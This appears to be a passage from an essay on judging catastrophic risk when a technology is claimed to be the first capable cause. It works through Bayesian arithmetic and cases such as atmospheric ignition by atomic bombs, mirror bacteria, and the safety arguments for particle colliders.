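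When c is small, the likelihood ratio depends almost entirely on the expected number of capable technologies and the gap between the two hypotheses' chances of catastrophe. The ratio is close to e raised to the power of minus their product. The record is therefore weaker evidence against a milder claim of danger, even though a 2 percent chance of ending civilization is still an enormous risk. If the dangerous hypothesis gives a capable technology a 2 percent chance of causing the catastrophe instead of 20 percent, its probability stays at 45 percent when c is 0.1. Even if all 100 past technologies were certainly capable, its probability would fall only to 13 percent, which would not rule it out.

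The independence assumption also matters, and it favours the skeptic. If there is instead a 10 percent chance that all 100 technologies were capable and a 90 percent chance that none was, each technology still has a 10 percent chance of having been capable. But a quiet past then lowers the probability of the dangerous hypothesis only from 50 percent to 48 percent, compared with 12 percent under independence. Even if the chance that all were capable was one half, the dangerous hypothesis would still have a probability of 34 percent. The probability falls less because there is a large chance that the past contained no opportunities for catastrophe, in which case it would have been quiet however dangerous capable technologies are.

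Which version is closer to the truth depends on why anyone doubts that past technologies were incapable. If the doomsayer says they all lacked one necessary ingredient, such as the ability to copy themselves, the main doubt may be whether that ingredient is necessary, and a mistake about it would affect the case for every technology at once. If each technology had its own possible route to disaster, the doubts are separate, and even small ones add up. One good reason that covers every past technology therefore supports the doomsayer much better than a hundred fairly good reasons that cover one each, though it still needs evidence.

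### Back to the prior

If the reply succeeds completely, the skeptic and the doomsayer go back to the probabilities they held before anyone mentioned the record, whether those were 50 percent or one in a million. The doomsayer has removed an argument for safety without supplying one for danger. The doomsayer also can't say that a catastrophe is overdue because there has never been one, since that would treat the record as evidence.

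The 50 percent in these examples was chosen only to make the arithmetic easy to follow, and nothing in the reply supports it. Laplace's rule does give one half when there are no relevant past trials, but it gives the same figure for any untried invention, however harmless, so it gives a doomsayer no particular reason to expect a catastrophe. If the reply succeeds, a better prior has to come from something other than the past record.

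The probability of catastrophe also differs from the probability of the dangerous hypothesis. If the new technology is certainly capable and the two hypotheses are equally likely, its chance of causing the catastrophe is the average of 0.2 and 0.001, or about 10 percent. If it has only an even chance of being capable, that figure falls to 5 percent. If all 100 past technologies were certainly capable, the record almost rules out the dangerous hypothesis, but a capable new technology still carries the 0.1 percent risk it has under the safe hypothesis.

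The rise from 5 percent to 10 comes from learning that the new technology could cause the catastrophe. The claim that earlier technologies could not is separate, though doomsayers often make both claims at once, and the same facts may support both. If an engineer shows that a new machine can do something no earlier machine could, and that this ability could lead to disaster, that is an equally good reason to worry with or without a record of the past.

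### A model with a start date

Some quantitative models include the first-cause reply as an assumption. In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, Clancy (2024) asks whether faster science is worth having if it also brings forward the day when small groups can engineer viruses deadlier than any in nature. He calls the period after that day the "time of perils" and sets its start at about 2037 or 2038. Until then, he sets the yearly risk of human extinction from an engineered virus at zero, because he assumes nobody can yet make a virus able to cause it. After that, the yearly risk is constant.

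In this model, the chance of getting through any year before the start date without such an extinction is exactly 1, whatever the risk in later years. The lack of one in 2025 is therefore no evidence about how dangerous 2045 will be.

Clancy couldn't get the later risk from the record, so he took it from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament. Superforecasters' answers imply a yearly extinction risk of about 1 in 625,000 once the time of perils begins. There were only 14 biosecurity experts, and their answers imply about 1 in 4,375. The estimates differ by a factor of more than 140, but both fit the years before the start date perfectly.

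The model's answer depends largely on whether it uses the experts' or the superforecasters' figures. Clancy compares the status quo with a world that pauses science for one year, delaying the time of perils by a year. On the experts' figures, the pause is worthwhile if the long-run future, after some great transformation of society, is worth more than roughly 100 to 500 years of the world's present welfare. On the superforecasters' figures, that future would have to be worth at least 19,000 such years, and in one version of the model 91,000.

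Clancy presents zero risk before 2037 as an assumption and calls it conservative, because it makes delaying the time of perils look more valuable. It does this by raising the yearly risk after 2037. After Clancy's adjustments, the experts' forecast implies a 1.43 percent chance of extinction from an engineered virus by 2100. Spread evenly over the 77 years from 2023, that is about 0.019 percent a year. Spread over only the 63 years from 2037, it is 0.023 percent a year. The assumption moves risk to later years without changing the total, which comes from the forecasters.

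The model sets the risk before 2037 at zero only for extinction. In the model, an engineered virus could already kill more than a tenth of humanity before then, and the experts' figures put a person's yearly chance of dying in an engineered pandemic at 0.0075 percent before 2037 and 0.046 percent after. The years before 2037 therefore count as exposure to the risk of a very bad pandemic, but not of extinction. A doomsayer who relied on this model could use the first-cause reply for extinction, but would have to accept the record as evidence about smaller catastrophes.

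A few of the experts were so pessimistic about the near future that their forecasts don't fit a start date in the 2030s. Clancy tested similar forecasts, which gave a 5 percent chance by 2030 of an engineered pandemic that kills more than 1 percent of humanity, and found that they implied a higher yearly risk before 2030 than in the two decades after it. He suggests that such people are better described as believing that the time of perils has already begun, in which case some years without a catastrophe already count as exposure.

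Clancy also grants that the danger might rise gradually instead of starting in a single year. A sudden start means c = 0 for every year before the start date. If the danger rose gradually, the years just before that date would carry some risk, and getting through them without a catastrophe would be slight evidence that the danger is smaller than the experts fear.

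## What it takes to show that a technology is the first capable cause

Anyone who calls a technology the first that could cause a catastrophe is claiming both that no earlier technology could and that this one can. The first-cause reply depends only on the claim about the past, but a warning depends on both. Either claim can be true without the other, and they require different evidence.

As the arithmetic for 100 technologies showed, the best support for the claim that no earlier technology could have caused the catastrophe is a single ingredient that the catastrophe requires and they all lacked. A new technology that has this ingredient may still be incapable, because the catastrophe may require other things too. A car can't start without a battery, but fitting one won't help if the tank is empty. To show that a technology is capable, a doomsayer has to trace a route from it to the catastrophe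 and show that each step could happen.

### Arguing in a circle

The absence of a catastrophe can be evidence that earlier technologies couldn't cause it, but it doesn't show that a new one can. Suppose burglars have often tried to break into a jeweller's safe over the past fifty years, and none has succeeded. The jeweller concludes that none of them had a tool that could open it, and warns that a new drill will. Their failures are good evidence about the old tools, but they don't support his warning, because the drill might fail too. To find out whether it would, he has to learn about the drill and the steel.

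The same problem appears in a calculation with three hypotheses about a catastrophe, each with a prior of one third. Suppose that if earlier technologies could cause the catastrophe, there was a 90 percent chance that one of them would have done so by now.

| Hypothesis | Prior | Chance of a quiet past | Probability after a quiet past |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the new technology is capable | 33.3% | 100% | 47.6% |
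| No technology is capable, old or new | 33.3% | 100% | 47.6% |
| Earlier technologies were capable, and so is the new one | 33.3% | 10% | 4.8% |

The absence of a past catastrophe raises the probability that earlier technologies were incapable from 67 percent to 95 percent. But it lowers the probability that the new technology is capable from 67 percent to 52 percent, because it is evidence against the third hypothesis, that all the technologies are capable. It doesn't favor either of the first two hypotheses over the other, since both imply that no catastrophe would have happened.

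A doomsayer reasons in a circle by using the absence of a catastrophe to show that earlier technologies were incapable of causing one, and then claiming that, because they were incapable, its absence is no evidence about the new technology. That would leave the probability that the new technology is capable at 67 percent, when the same evidence should have lowered it to 52 percent.

Avoiding this requires a reason to think earlier technologies were incapable that would convince someone who didn't know whether the catastrophe had ever happened. Physicists had such a reason during the Second World War.

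### Could an atomic bomb set fire to the air?

The first atomic bombs got their energy from fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei. Hackaday's *Why Nuclear Bombs Can't Set the World on Fire* (2023) traces the fear that such a bomb could ignite the planet to the physicist Edward Teller, as early as 1942. Teller suggested that the bomb's heat might make light nuclei in the air or sea fuse. Fusion would release more energy, which would heat the surrounding air or water until it fused too, and the reaction might spread around the world. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the bomb project, who later recalled thinking that this "would be the ultimate catastrophe".

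The record of earlier explosives was no evidence about the danger of igniting the air, because dynamite reaches only a few thousand degrees, which is far too cool for nitrogen nuclei to fuse. This reason comes from physics and doesn't depend on knowing whether the air has ever ignited.

Los Alamos physicists Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out their calculation in report LA-602. It is dated August 1946, a year after the first bomb test, and may not follow the wartime reasoning exactly. They started from the fact that a reaction can spread only if each newly heated region of air gains more energy from fusion than it loses. They concentrated on reactions between nitrogen nuclei, which they considered the most dangerous in air. Where they were unsure of a quantity, they deliberately exaggerated the danger. In one version, for instance, they assumed that two nitrogen nuclei react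 every time they touch.

Very hot air also loses energy, because its electrons give off radiation and air is so transparent to that radiation that it escapes. The three physicists calculated the energy gains and losses over a wide range of temperatures and found that the losses were always larger. But the ratio of losses to gains, which they called the safety factor, shrank as the air got hotter. It was only about 1.6 at a temperature just above 10 million electronvolts, which is more than 100 billion degrees.

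They then asked whether any bomb could heat enough air to that temperature. Such a bomb would have needed a volume of more than 1,000 cubic metres, the size of a cube ten metres on each side, which was far bigger than any bomb then under consideration. Even with such a bomb, they expected the fire to go out, because in a large enough mass of hot air the escaping radiation would collide with electrons and carry off still more energy.

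The report ends less confidently than these results might suggest. As *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* recounts, Konopinski and his colleagues admitted that the reaction might conceivably spread in some more complicated way that their analysis didn't cover. They thought further work highly desirable, because the argument was complex and had no satisfactory experimental basis. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos, remembered the matter as more settled. In a 1991 interview, quoted by the Physics Forums user undefined314, he said that Konopinski had shown ignition to be "incredibly impossible".

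Later work supported Bethe. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, of the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, calculated what it would take for a nuclear explosion to spread without limit, and concluded that it couldn't happen in the Earth's atmosphere or oceans. Igniting the sea would require raising its content of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, about twentyfold and then setting off a bomb of 20 million megatons. The largest bomb ever tested was about 50 megatons. A result like this is more reassuring than a safety factor of 1.6 because it shows how far real conditions are from those needed for disaster.

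According to *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Compton reportedly said in a published interview with the novelist Pearl Buck that he would have stopped the tests if the chance of global catastrophe had exceeded three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. According to the paper, it is hard to see how any meaningful calculation could have produced such a figure. A possible reason is that the safety factor in LA-602 is a ratio of two energies, which doesn't give the probability of disaster. That probability would depend mostly on the chance that the physicists had made a mistake. If there was a 1-in-1,000 chance that they had overlooked something important, and a 1-in-100 chance that the oversight was fatal, the risk would have been ten in a million, more than three times Compton's limit.

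Someone who warned in 1944 that an atomic bomb would ignite the air could have said, correctly, that no earlier explosive was able to do so and that the record of earlier explosives was therefore no comfort. That would have answered a skeptic who pointed to the record, but the bomb couldn't ignite the air either.

### Mirror bacteria and the claim about the past

A more recent warning concerns mirror bacteria, which nobody has made. Many molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of hands. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed components. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms.

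In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, published in *Science* in December 2024, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues warned that nobody should make mirror bacteria. They argued that such bacteria could cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants, and spread through many of the world's ecosystems. The 38 researchers included some who had once regarded making mirror bacteria as a long-term goal.

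For mirror life, the case that nothing earlier could have caused the catastrophe is unusually strong. Adamala and colleagues explain that mirror life can't arise from existing life, because evolution works in small steps and could not reverse the handedness of even one kind of complex molecule, let alone all of them at once. This explanation isn't circular, because it doesn't rely on the absence of past mirror plagues.

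*Biological risk from the mirror world*, an online essay supporting the warning, attributes the record argument to an imagined skeptic, who asks why we should worry about mirror life now when it hasn't evolved in 3.5 billion years. The essay answers that laboratories have been trying to create it. If evolution could never have produced mirror life, those 3.5 billion years contained no opportunities for a mirror plague, so they count as zero exposure.

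The microbiologists Imperiale and Casadevall (2026) point out a possible gap in this argument. In *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma*, they accept that mirror life is very unlikely to have evolved from known life, but note that it could have originated separately early in the Earth's history. Scientists can't grow an estimated 99 percent of microbes in the laboratory, and some of those might conceivably be unrecognized mirror organisms. If so, other organisms may already be able to cope with them, and the danger would be smaller.

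Imperiale and Casadevall stress that they have no evidence that such organisms exist. Someone who thought there was a 5 percent chance that they do, and that their existence would remove the danger completely, should reduce an estimate of the danger by only a twentieth. The two microbiologists still conclude that the risks of making mirror organisms far outweigh the benefits. A skeptic would have to find evidence that such organisms exist before using the record to argue against the danger.

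### Are mirror bacteria capable?

Most of the dispute is about the second claim. Adamala and colleagues argue for it in several steps. Mirror bacteria could feed outside a laboratory, because some nutrients have no handedness. Immune systems recognize invaders largely by the shapes of their molecules, so they might barely respond to bacteria whose molecules are mirror images of the usual ones. Many of the viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check would be ineffective against mirror bacteria for a similar reason. With so few enemies, mirror bacteria could spread widely, and nobody could then remove them.

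Adamala and colleagues "cannot rule out" a scenario in which mirror bacteria kill a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans, and they call their analysis "necessarily uncertain". That is a weaker claim than saying that mirror bacteria are capable of it. In the earlier arithmetic, this means they give the second claim a probability too large to ignore, but don't put a number on it.

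They also say that nobody should create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence emerges that the organisms would not be extraordinarily dangerous, which puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to build one. Such a rule may be sensible when a mistake would be irreversible, but adopting it isn't evidence that the catastrophe is possible.

Cooper and Sweere (2026) argue in *Microbial Primer* that the evidence about mirror organisms is better than one might expect, given that none exists. They point out that chemists have made and studied individual mirror molecules for decades, so researchers can test how those molecules interact with ordinary life without making a mirror cell. Cooper signed the 2024 warning, and Sweere works for the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, which organizes discussions of the risks.

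Cooper and Sweere also compare mirror bacteria with two inherited immune disorders that each disable part of the body's defences. These disorders cause severe infections from early life and kill at least 40 percent of patients despite aggressive treatment. Mirror bacteria would probably get past more of the defences than either disorder removes. Cooper and Sweere acknowledge that the comparison is imperfect. One difference favours the skeptic, because ordinary bacteria can infect these patients using specialized mechanisms for invading and damaging tissue, and mirror versions of those mechanisms would probably fail. Cooper and Sweere reply that a bacterium could do serious harm just by continuing to multiply inside the body.

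A population of mirror bacteria would grow only if its births exceeded its deaths, much as the fire in LA-602 could spread only if it gained more energy than it lost. Konopinski and his colleagues could calculate the gains and losses and show that the losses were always larger. Biologists can't yet do this for mirror bacteria, which would probably grow slowly because most food would have the wrong handedness, but would also have fewer enemies. Nor do biologists know how the body's remaining defences would combine. Defences that still function could partly make up for the others if they work independently, but if each depends on the one before, a single failure could disable them all.

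Critics give more weight to the handicaps mirror bacteria would face. The biochemist Andrew Ellington objected in *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* (Scientific American, December 2024) that they would be at a gross disadvantage against ordinary competitors. Scientists at a British government meeting in January 2025 concluded that the mismatch between mirror and ordinary molecules might protect the host as well as the invader. According to the Government Office for Science's *Mirror life* (2025), nobody knows how far a reduced ability to cause disease would offset the ability to escape immune systems. Imperiale and Casadevall add that the immune system would not be completely defenceless. Some natural bacteria have reversed amino acids in their outer coats, and animals can make antibodies against them.

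Another objection is that the subject is premature. Cara (2026), in *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?*, quotes one respondent who takes the threat "not at all" seriously because nobody has come close to making mirror life. That is a reason to doubt that the danger is near, but it isn't evidence about what a mirror bacterium would do if somebody made one. Richard Robinson, a materials scientist at Cornell University, gave Cara the more relevant answer that nobody knows whether such organisms would be viable, competitive or stable outside very controlled conditions.

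Scientists have drawn opposite conclusions about the danger of mirror life from the same fact, its mismatch with ordinary life. *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life* reports that the geneticist George Church and the writer Ed Regis, in their book *Regenesis*, proposed mirror life as a self-contained system that would not affect other organisms. Church told the magazine *Wired* in 2010 that mirror pathogens could not infect us, but in 2024 he signed the warning. Everyone already knew that mirror life would be new and mismatched with ordinary life, and people's views of the danger changed only when they thought through what the mismatch would do to immune systems and predators.

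### The state of the debate in 2025 and 2026

Since the warning, policy has changed faster than the evidence. Ireland (2026) reports in *Danger in the mirror* that several American funders have ruled out paying for attempts to create mirror life, and that UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium. None existed when he wrote in February 2026, though the scientists behind the warning didn't believe that anyone was still trying to make mirror bacteria. But *Mirror life at the crossroads*, a report on symposia in Japan, describes a speaker who set out the advantages that mirror life might bring in drug discovery and new materials.

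Adamala and colleagues thought the ability to make mirror life was probably at least a decade away, while participants at the British meeting reached some consensus on "at least decades". *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) gives a range of 10 to 30 years.

The evidence on capability has changed less. Ireland writes that it is still uncertain whether mirror bacteria would escape our immune defences. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in Britain, told him that testing whether the immune system would detect them "shouldn't be hard" with a laboratory and some funding. The centre has listed experiments that would not bring anyone closer to making a mirror organism. Participants at the British meeting were less hopeful and expected many of the risks to remain unknown unless mirror life existed. Even so, a strong immune response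 to mirror molecules would weaken one of the main steps in the warning, and no response would strengthen it. Either result would be better evidence about the danger than the absence of mirror life for 3.5 billion years.

### When does "first" begin?

Whether a technology is the first capable cause also depends on how much of it a catastrophe would take. One bomb would have been enough if Teller's fear had been correct, but other nuclear dangers require many. Reines (1947) estimated how many atomic bombs it would take to pollute the air with radioactivity, in *Radioactive Pollution of the Earth's Atmosphere*. In 1945, scientists at Los Alamos estimated that worldwide destruction would take between ten and 100 "super" bombs, the much more powerful weapons now called hydrogen bombs, according to Business Insider's *Here's How Many 'Super Nukes' American Scientists Thought It Would Take*. They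 thought that the most widespread damage might come from radioactive poisoning.

The date when nuclear weapons first became able to destroy civilization depends on which weapons, and how many, that would take. If a single fission bomb could have done it, the date is July 1945. If it took one hydrogen bomb, the date is November 1952, when the United States tested the first full-scale one. If it took 100 hydrogen bombs, the date is later still and depends on the growth of nuclear arsenals. A skeptic in 1950 could have pointed out that civilization had survived five years with atomic bombs, but those years count as exposure to the risk only under the first of these three assumptions.

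If causing the catastrophe takes 100 bombs, each bomb is only a contributing cause, because it can't cause the catastrophe without other things, such as the other bombs, aircraft or missiles to deliver them, and a decision to use them all. The catastrophe becomes possible when the last necessary piece is in place, and that piece may not be the one people fear. Suppose an old disease could end civilization only if it reached every continent within a few weeks. The first capable cause would then be the disease combined with air travel. The disease's long history before aircraft would be no reason to think we are safe from it now, even though the disease itself had not changed.

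This complication applies even to mirror bacteria, although a single one could multiply without help. Cooper and Sweere warn that one escape might be irreversible if the bacteria established themselves, but they expect the first mirror microbes to be fragile and to survive only in tightly controlled laboratory conditions. On their account, the first capable cause would be a later strain hardy enough to live outdoors, not the first mirror cell. Any years without a catastrophe between the two would be little evidence of how dangerous the hardier strain would be.

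The existing mirror molecules are even further from the threshold. Participants at the British meeting insisted on distinguishing them from organisms that can reproduce, partly so that regulating the organisms would not stop useful work on the molecules. This distinction also means that a skeptic can't count the decades of harmless mirror molecules as a period when mirror bacteria could have caused a plague but didn't.

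A doomsayer can abuse this flexibility by moving the threshold whenever a feared technology arrives and nothing happens. If one bomb proves harmless to civilization, the doomsayer can claim that the danger was always 100 bombs, and if 100 prove harmless, that it was always 1,000. Sometimes a later threshold is correct, as it was for radioactive pollution, which had always depended on the number of bombs. Saying in advance how much of the technology would be enough, and why, helps distinguish the two situations. For mirror life, the threshold might be a self-sustaining bacterium able to live outdoors. If somebody makes one and it escapes, the years that follow will count as exposure.

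## When nature has already run the experiment

Exposure can begin long before anyone builds the technology. Suppose a company starts bottling water from a spring that villagers have drunk from for centuries. The villagers' good health is evidence that the bottled water is safe, as long as bottling doesn't change it. Similarly, a machine may be the first human invention to do something that nature has always done. It then has a *natural precedent*, and the skeptic can count nature's trials as well as ours. Mirror bacteria have no known precedent, but particle colliders do, and physicists have argued at length about how good it is.

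### Three ways a collider might destroy the Earth

The dispute was about two colliders, machines that drive two beams of particles into each other at nearly the speed of light. The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), at the Brookhaven laboratory in New York State, collided gold nuclei. The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), at the CERN laboratory near Geneva, collides protons and sometimes lead nuclei.

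One fear concerned *strangelets*, hypothetical lumps of matter that contain "strange" quarks as well as the two kinds in ordinary nuclei. Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, list four conditions for a disaster. Strange matter would have to be stable, very small lumps of it would have to last for a while, the collider would have to be able to make such a lump, and the lump would have to be negatively charged. A positive strangelet would do no harm because it would repel nuclei, but a negative one would attract and absorb them, and might continue until it had converted the whole planet into a ball about 100 metres in radius.

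Another fear was *vacuum decay*. Empty space may not be in its lowest possible energy state. If it isn't, a violent enough collision might create a bubble of the lower state, which would expand at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.

The third fear was that the LHC would make microscopic black holes, which is possible in some theories with extra dimensions of space. Physicists expect such black holes to evaporate almost at once through Hawking radiation, but nobody has observed this process directly. If they didn't evaporate, one might settle inside the Earth and slowly swallow it.

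### Cosmic rays as a natural collider

Cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have struck the Earth since it formed, and some carry far more energy than any collider can supply. These collisions happened long before the LHC, even though a doomsayer could correctly say that no earlier machine had produced them. According to *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008), a report for CERN, about 10^17 proton collisions would occur in each of the LHC's two main detectors over its planned life. More than 3 × 10^22 cosmic rays with at least the equivalent energy have already hit the Earth, which amounts to about 100,000 complete LHC programmes. The Sun has undergone the equivalent of about a billion programmes, and all the stars in the visible universe about 10^31.

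The larger bodies matter because the Earth's record alone can't rule out an unacceptable risk. If each programme counts as one trial, then by the rule of three, 100,000 safe trials put an upper bound of 3 in 100,000 on the chance that the next one destroys the planet, which is much too high. The Sun's record lowers the bound to 3 in a billion, and the record of all the stars lowers it to almost nothing.

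The Moon was the best comparison for strangelets because it has no atmosphere to protect it and has iron in its surface. Jaffe and colleagues estimated that fast iron nuclei have struck iron there about 10^28 times, though mostly at lower energies than RHIC's, and the Moon is still made of ordinary matter. For vacuum decay, they relied on a 1983 calculation by the astrophysicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees. It implied that about 10^47 collisions like RHIC's had occurred in the part of the universe that could have affected us by now. RHIC would add about 2 × 10^11. They divided RHIC's collisions by the natural ones and estimated that the chance of RHIC triggering vacuum decay was below 2 × 10^-36.

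### Fast products and slow ones

The obvious objection is that a collider can create slower-moving products than a cosmic ray does. When a cosmic ray strikes the Earth, whatever it creates leaves at close to the speed of light, much as wreckage slides forward when a moving car hits a parked one. A collider's beams meet head-on, like two equal cars whose wreckage may stay where they crashed, so some of the products may be slow enough to remain in the Earth. Ellis and colleagues accept that this difference is significant.

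The speed of a collision's products makes no difference for a vacuum bubble, which would expand at the speed of light regardless, but it could determine whether a strangelet survives. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999) pointed out in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* that a fast strangelet would probably break up the first time it hit a nucleus, while one moving at less than about a tenth of the speed of light might survive and come to rest. The Moon could therefore have been hit 10^28 times without any of those collisions testing what a slow strangelet would do. Black holes raise a different problem, because a fast one with no electric charge would pass through the Earth and out the other side.

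In a narrower version of the first-cause reply, the doomsayer grants that nature has made the dangerous object but says that a collider would be the first thing to leave one inside a planet.

### White dwarfs and neutron stars

In *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, Giddings and Mangano (2008) answered the objection for black holes by looking for places where even the fast ones would stop. They assumed that Hawking radiation doesn't exist, although they thought the assumption was almost certainly false.

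Most of the black holes would start with an electric charge, since they would come from charged quarks. Electric forces would stop the lighter ones inside the Earth and the heavier ones inside the Sun. Both bodies have survived for billions of years, so charged black holes must be harmless. This argument doesn't cover black holes that lose their charge but don't evaporate. Giddings and Mangano knew of no consistent theory that allows this, because losing charge and evaporating rest on similar principles, but they assumed it anyway. Such a black hole would collide with only about one particle on its way through the Earth, and even the Sun couldn't stop it.

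A white dwarf is the remnant of a dead star, with roughly the Sun's mass packed into a body the size of the Earth. Cosmic rays hitting one would make black holes, its dense matter would stop them, and they would then consume it far faster than they could consume the Earth.

How much faster they would grow depends on the distance over which the extra dimensions strengthen gravity. If that distance is less than about 20 nanometres, a black hole inside the Earth would take longer than the Sun's remaining life to do any damage. If it is more than about 1.5 nanometres, black holes would destroy white dwarfs long before they reached the ages astronomers observe. The two ranges overlap, so at every distance either the Earth is safe for billions of years or the theory conflicts with the observed ages of white dwarfs.

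The argument depends on white dwarfs with enough mass and weak magnetic fields, since a strong field would reduce the energy of incoming cosmic rays. Giddings and Mangano listed eight such stars, one of which is about 2.5 billion years old.

Neutron stars are denser still, but their strong magnetic fields interfere with incoming cosmic rays, which are charged. Giddings and Mangano avoided this problem by considering neutron stars that orbit an ordinary star. A cosmic ray could hit the companion and make a black hole, which would have no charge and so could fly into the neutron star unaffected by the field. The black hole would destroy the neutron star within about ten million years, yet such pairs last for a billion years. This second argument is less secure because it would weaken if the most energetic cosmic rays were nearly all heavy nuclei, which divide their energy among many protons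 and neutrons.

At each uncertain point, Giddings and Mangano chose the assumption least favourable to their conclusion. They assumed that black holes would grow quickly in the Earth and slowly in the stars. This makes the stars' long survival a much stronger precedent than the Earth's, though it takes many more steps to establish.

### The RHIC bound and 120 deaths

Dar and colleagues had made a similar argument about slow strangelets nine years earlier. Cosmic rays occasionally collide head-on in space, as the beams do in a collider, and any strangelet they made would be slow. It would drift in the gas between the stars, and some of that gas would later collapse into new stars. A star that contained a dangerous strangelet would turn into strange matter and release enough energy to look like a supernova. Astronomers see only a few supernovae per galaxy every thousand years, so strangelets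 can't be destroying many stars.

From this, Dar and colleagues calculated that the chance of making a dangerous strangelet at RHIC was below 10^-19 per collision. At 2 × 10^10 collisions a year, that meant a chance below 2 in a billion per year, or 2 in 100 million over the planned ten years. They concluded that RHIC could safely run for 500 million years.

The physicist Adrian Kent objected in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*. If the risk were as high as the bound allowed, running RHIC for 500 million years would produce one dangerous strangelet on average, with about a 63 percent chance of at least one, which is hardly safe. He also multiplied the ten-year bound by the world's population, then about six billion, and got an expected 120 deaths. He argued that nobody would have authorized RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 members of the public. On the usual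 assumption that people dislike large risks, a small chance of killing everyone is at least as bad as the certain death of the expected number of people.

Kent was applying a standard that regulators already used, though De Rújula called the multiplication "absurd". British rules for nuclear waste rejected any yearly risk above one in a million of killing a handful of people. Scaling that up to the world's population suggests a limit of about 10^-15 a year, and Kent thought there was a respectable case for a far lower limit if future generations count.

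Kent stressed that his figure of 120 deaths from RHIC was a ceiling and that the true risk might well be zero. His criticism applies to anyone who claimed that the bound alone was reassuring enough. Jaffe and colleagues had made that mistake in their first draft, where they wrote that much weaker bounds, one of them about 1 in 10,000 by Kent's account, left "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent complained, they removed the phrase and said that their case rested on the physics of strangelets.

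Jaffe and colleagues also noted a gap in the precedent. A strangelet might last long enough to do damage near a collider but decay long before it could reach a new star, which would make the supernova record irrelevant. *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* examined flaws of this sort and found that they did not affect the theoretical arguments. Natural collisions also become rarer as their energy rises, so there is less precedent for a more powerful machine. The safety margin for the LHC's lead collisions, by Dar and colleagues' own method, was about 53,000 times smaller than RHIC's, which works out at a bound of about 1 in 10,000 a year. They advised finding a better argument.

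Experiments at RHIC later supplied evidence that colliders are unlikely to produce strangelets. Ellis and colleagues reported that collisions there produced particles in the proportions expected at a temperature of over a trillion degrees. Strangelets, like nuclei, would fall apart at such temperatures, and Ellis and colleagues compared the chance of making one to that of making an ice cube in a furnace. Collisions at the LHC would be at least as hot and would supply less of the dense nuclear matter that strangelets need. This evidence is based on an understanding of how particles form in collisions, so it would hold even if cosmic rays didn't exist.

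### Why the Earth's survival can't count

The figure of 2 × 10^-36 for vacuum decay is not corrected for survivorship bias. If any of those 10^47 collisions had set off a bubble that reached us, nobody would be here to count them. Tegmark and Bostrom raised this problem and also proposed a way to avoid it.

For strangelets and black holes, *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* uses as evidence the survival of bodies whose destruction would have left us alive. None of the planets from Mercury to Neptune has collapsed in 4.6 billion years, and astronomers can see many stars more than ten billion years old. These ages are fair evidence unless the destruction of those bodies would have destroyed the Earth too. The white dwarfs that Giddings and Mangano used are also free of selection bias, because we would have survived their destruction.

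This argument doesn't cover vacuum decay, because a bubble moving at the speed of light would reach us at the same moment as the first light from it. Tegmark and Bostrom therefore used the date of the Earth's formation, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. Many habitable planets formed earlier. If catastrophes were frequent, few places would stay intact long enough to form a planet as late as ours and then produce observers. With one catastrophe per billion years on average, a planet formed nine billion years after the Big Bang would be less than 2 percent as likely to reach a given age as one formed after five billion.

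They combined this reasoning with an estimate of when habitable planets formed, and concluded with 99.9 percent confidence that such catastrophes strike a given place less often than about once per billion years. At 95 percent confidence, the limit was about once per 2.5 billion years.

The bound covers natural events that would destroy or permanently sterilize a planet, whether or not anyone has thought of them. Tegmark and Bostrom's examples include vacuum decay, black holes, strangelets, asteroids, nearby exploding stars and even hostile robots from another civilization. It doesn't cover nuclear war, engineered microbes or anything else that only human technology makes possible. It also doesn't cover a natural disaster that kills every human but leaves the planet habitable.

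Colliders are an exception among technologies because they imitate a natural event. If nature produces equivalent collisions at least 1,000 times as often as colliders do, an upper limit of one natural catastrophe per billion years implies an upper limit of one in a trillion per year for colliders. Over ten years, that limit is still very low, but it is more than a trillion trillion times higher than the one that ignored survivorship.

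### When the safety argument is itself wrong

Numbers this small invite the question of whether somebody has made a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, observed that a safety report gives the probability of catastrophe *if its argument is sound*. The probability that people should care about also includes the case where it isn't:

P(X) = P(X if A) × P(A) + P(X if not A) × P(not A)

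Here X is the catastrophe and A is the claim that the argument is sound. Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion. If its argument has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, and the chance of catastrophe would be 1 in 1,000 if it were, the second term is one in a million. The real risk is then about 1,000 times the reported one, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

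To gauge how often such arguments are flawed, Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them received the scrutiny given to the leading ones. They counted about 30 steps in the strangelet calculation by Dar and colleagues. Even if each step had only a 1-in-10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3 percent. RHIC had been running for five years before anyone corrected the survivorship mistake in its safety case. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a law article, argues that the errors found in the RHIC papers are a reason to take seriously the possibility that Giddings and Mangano's paper might contain undiscovered errors.

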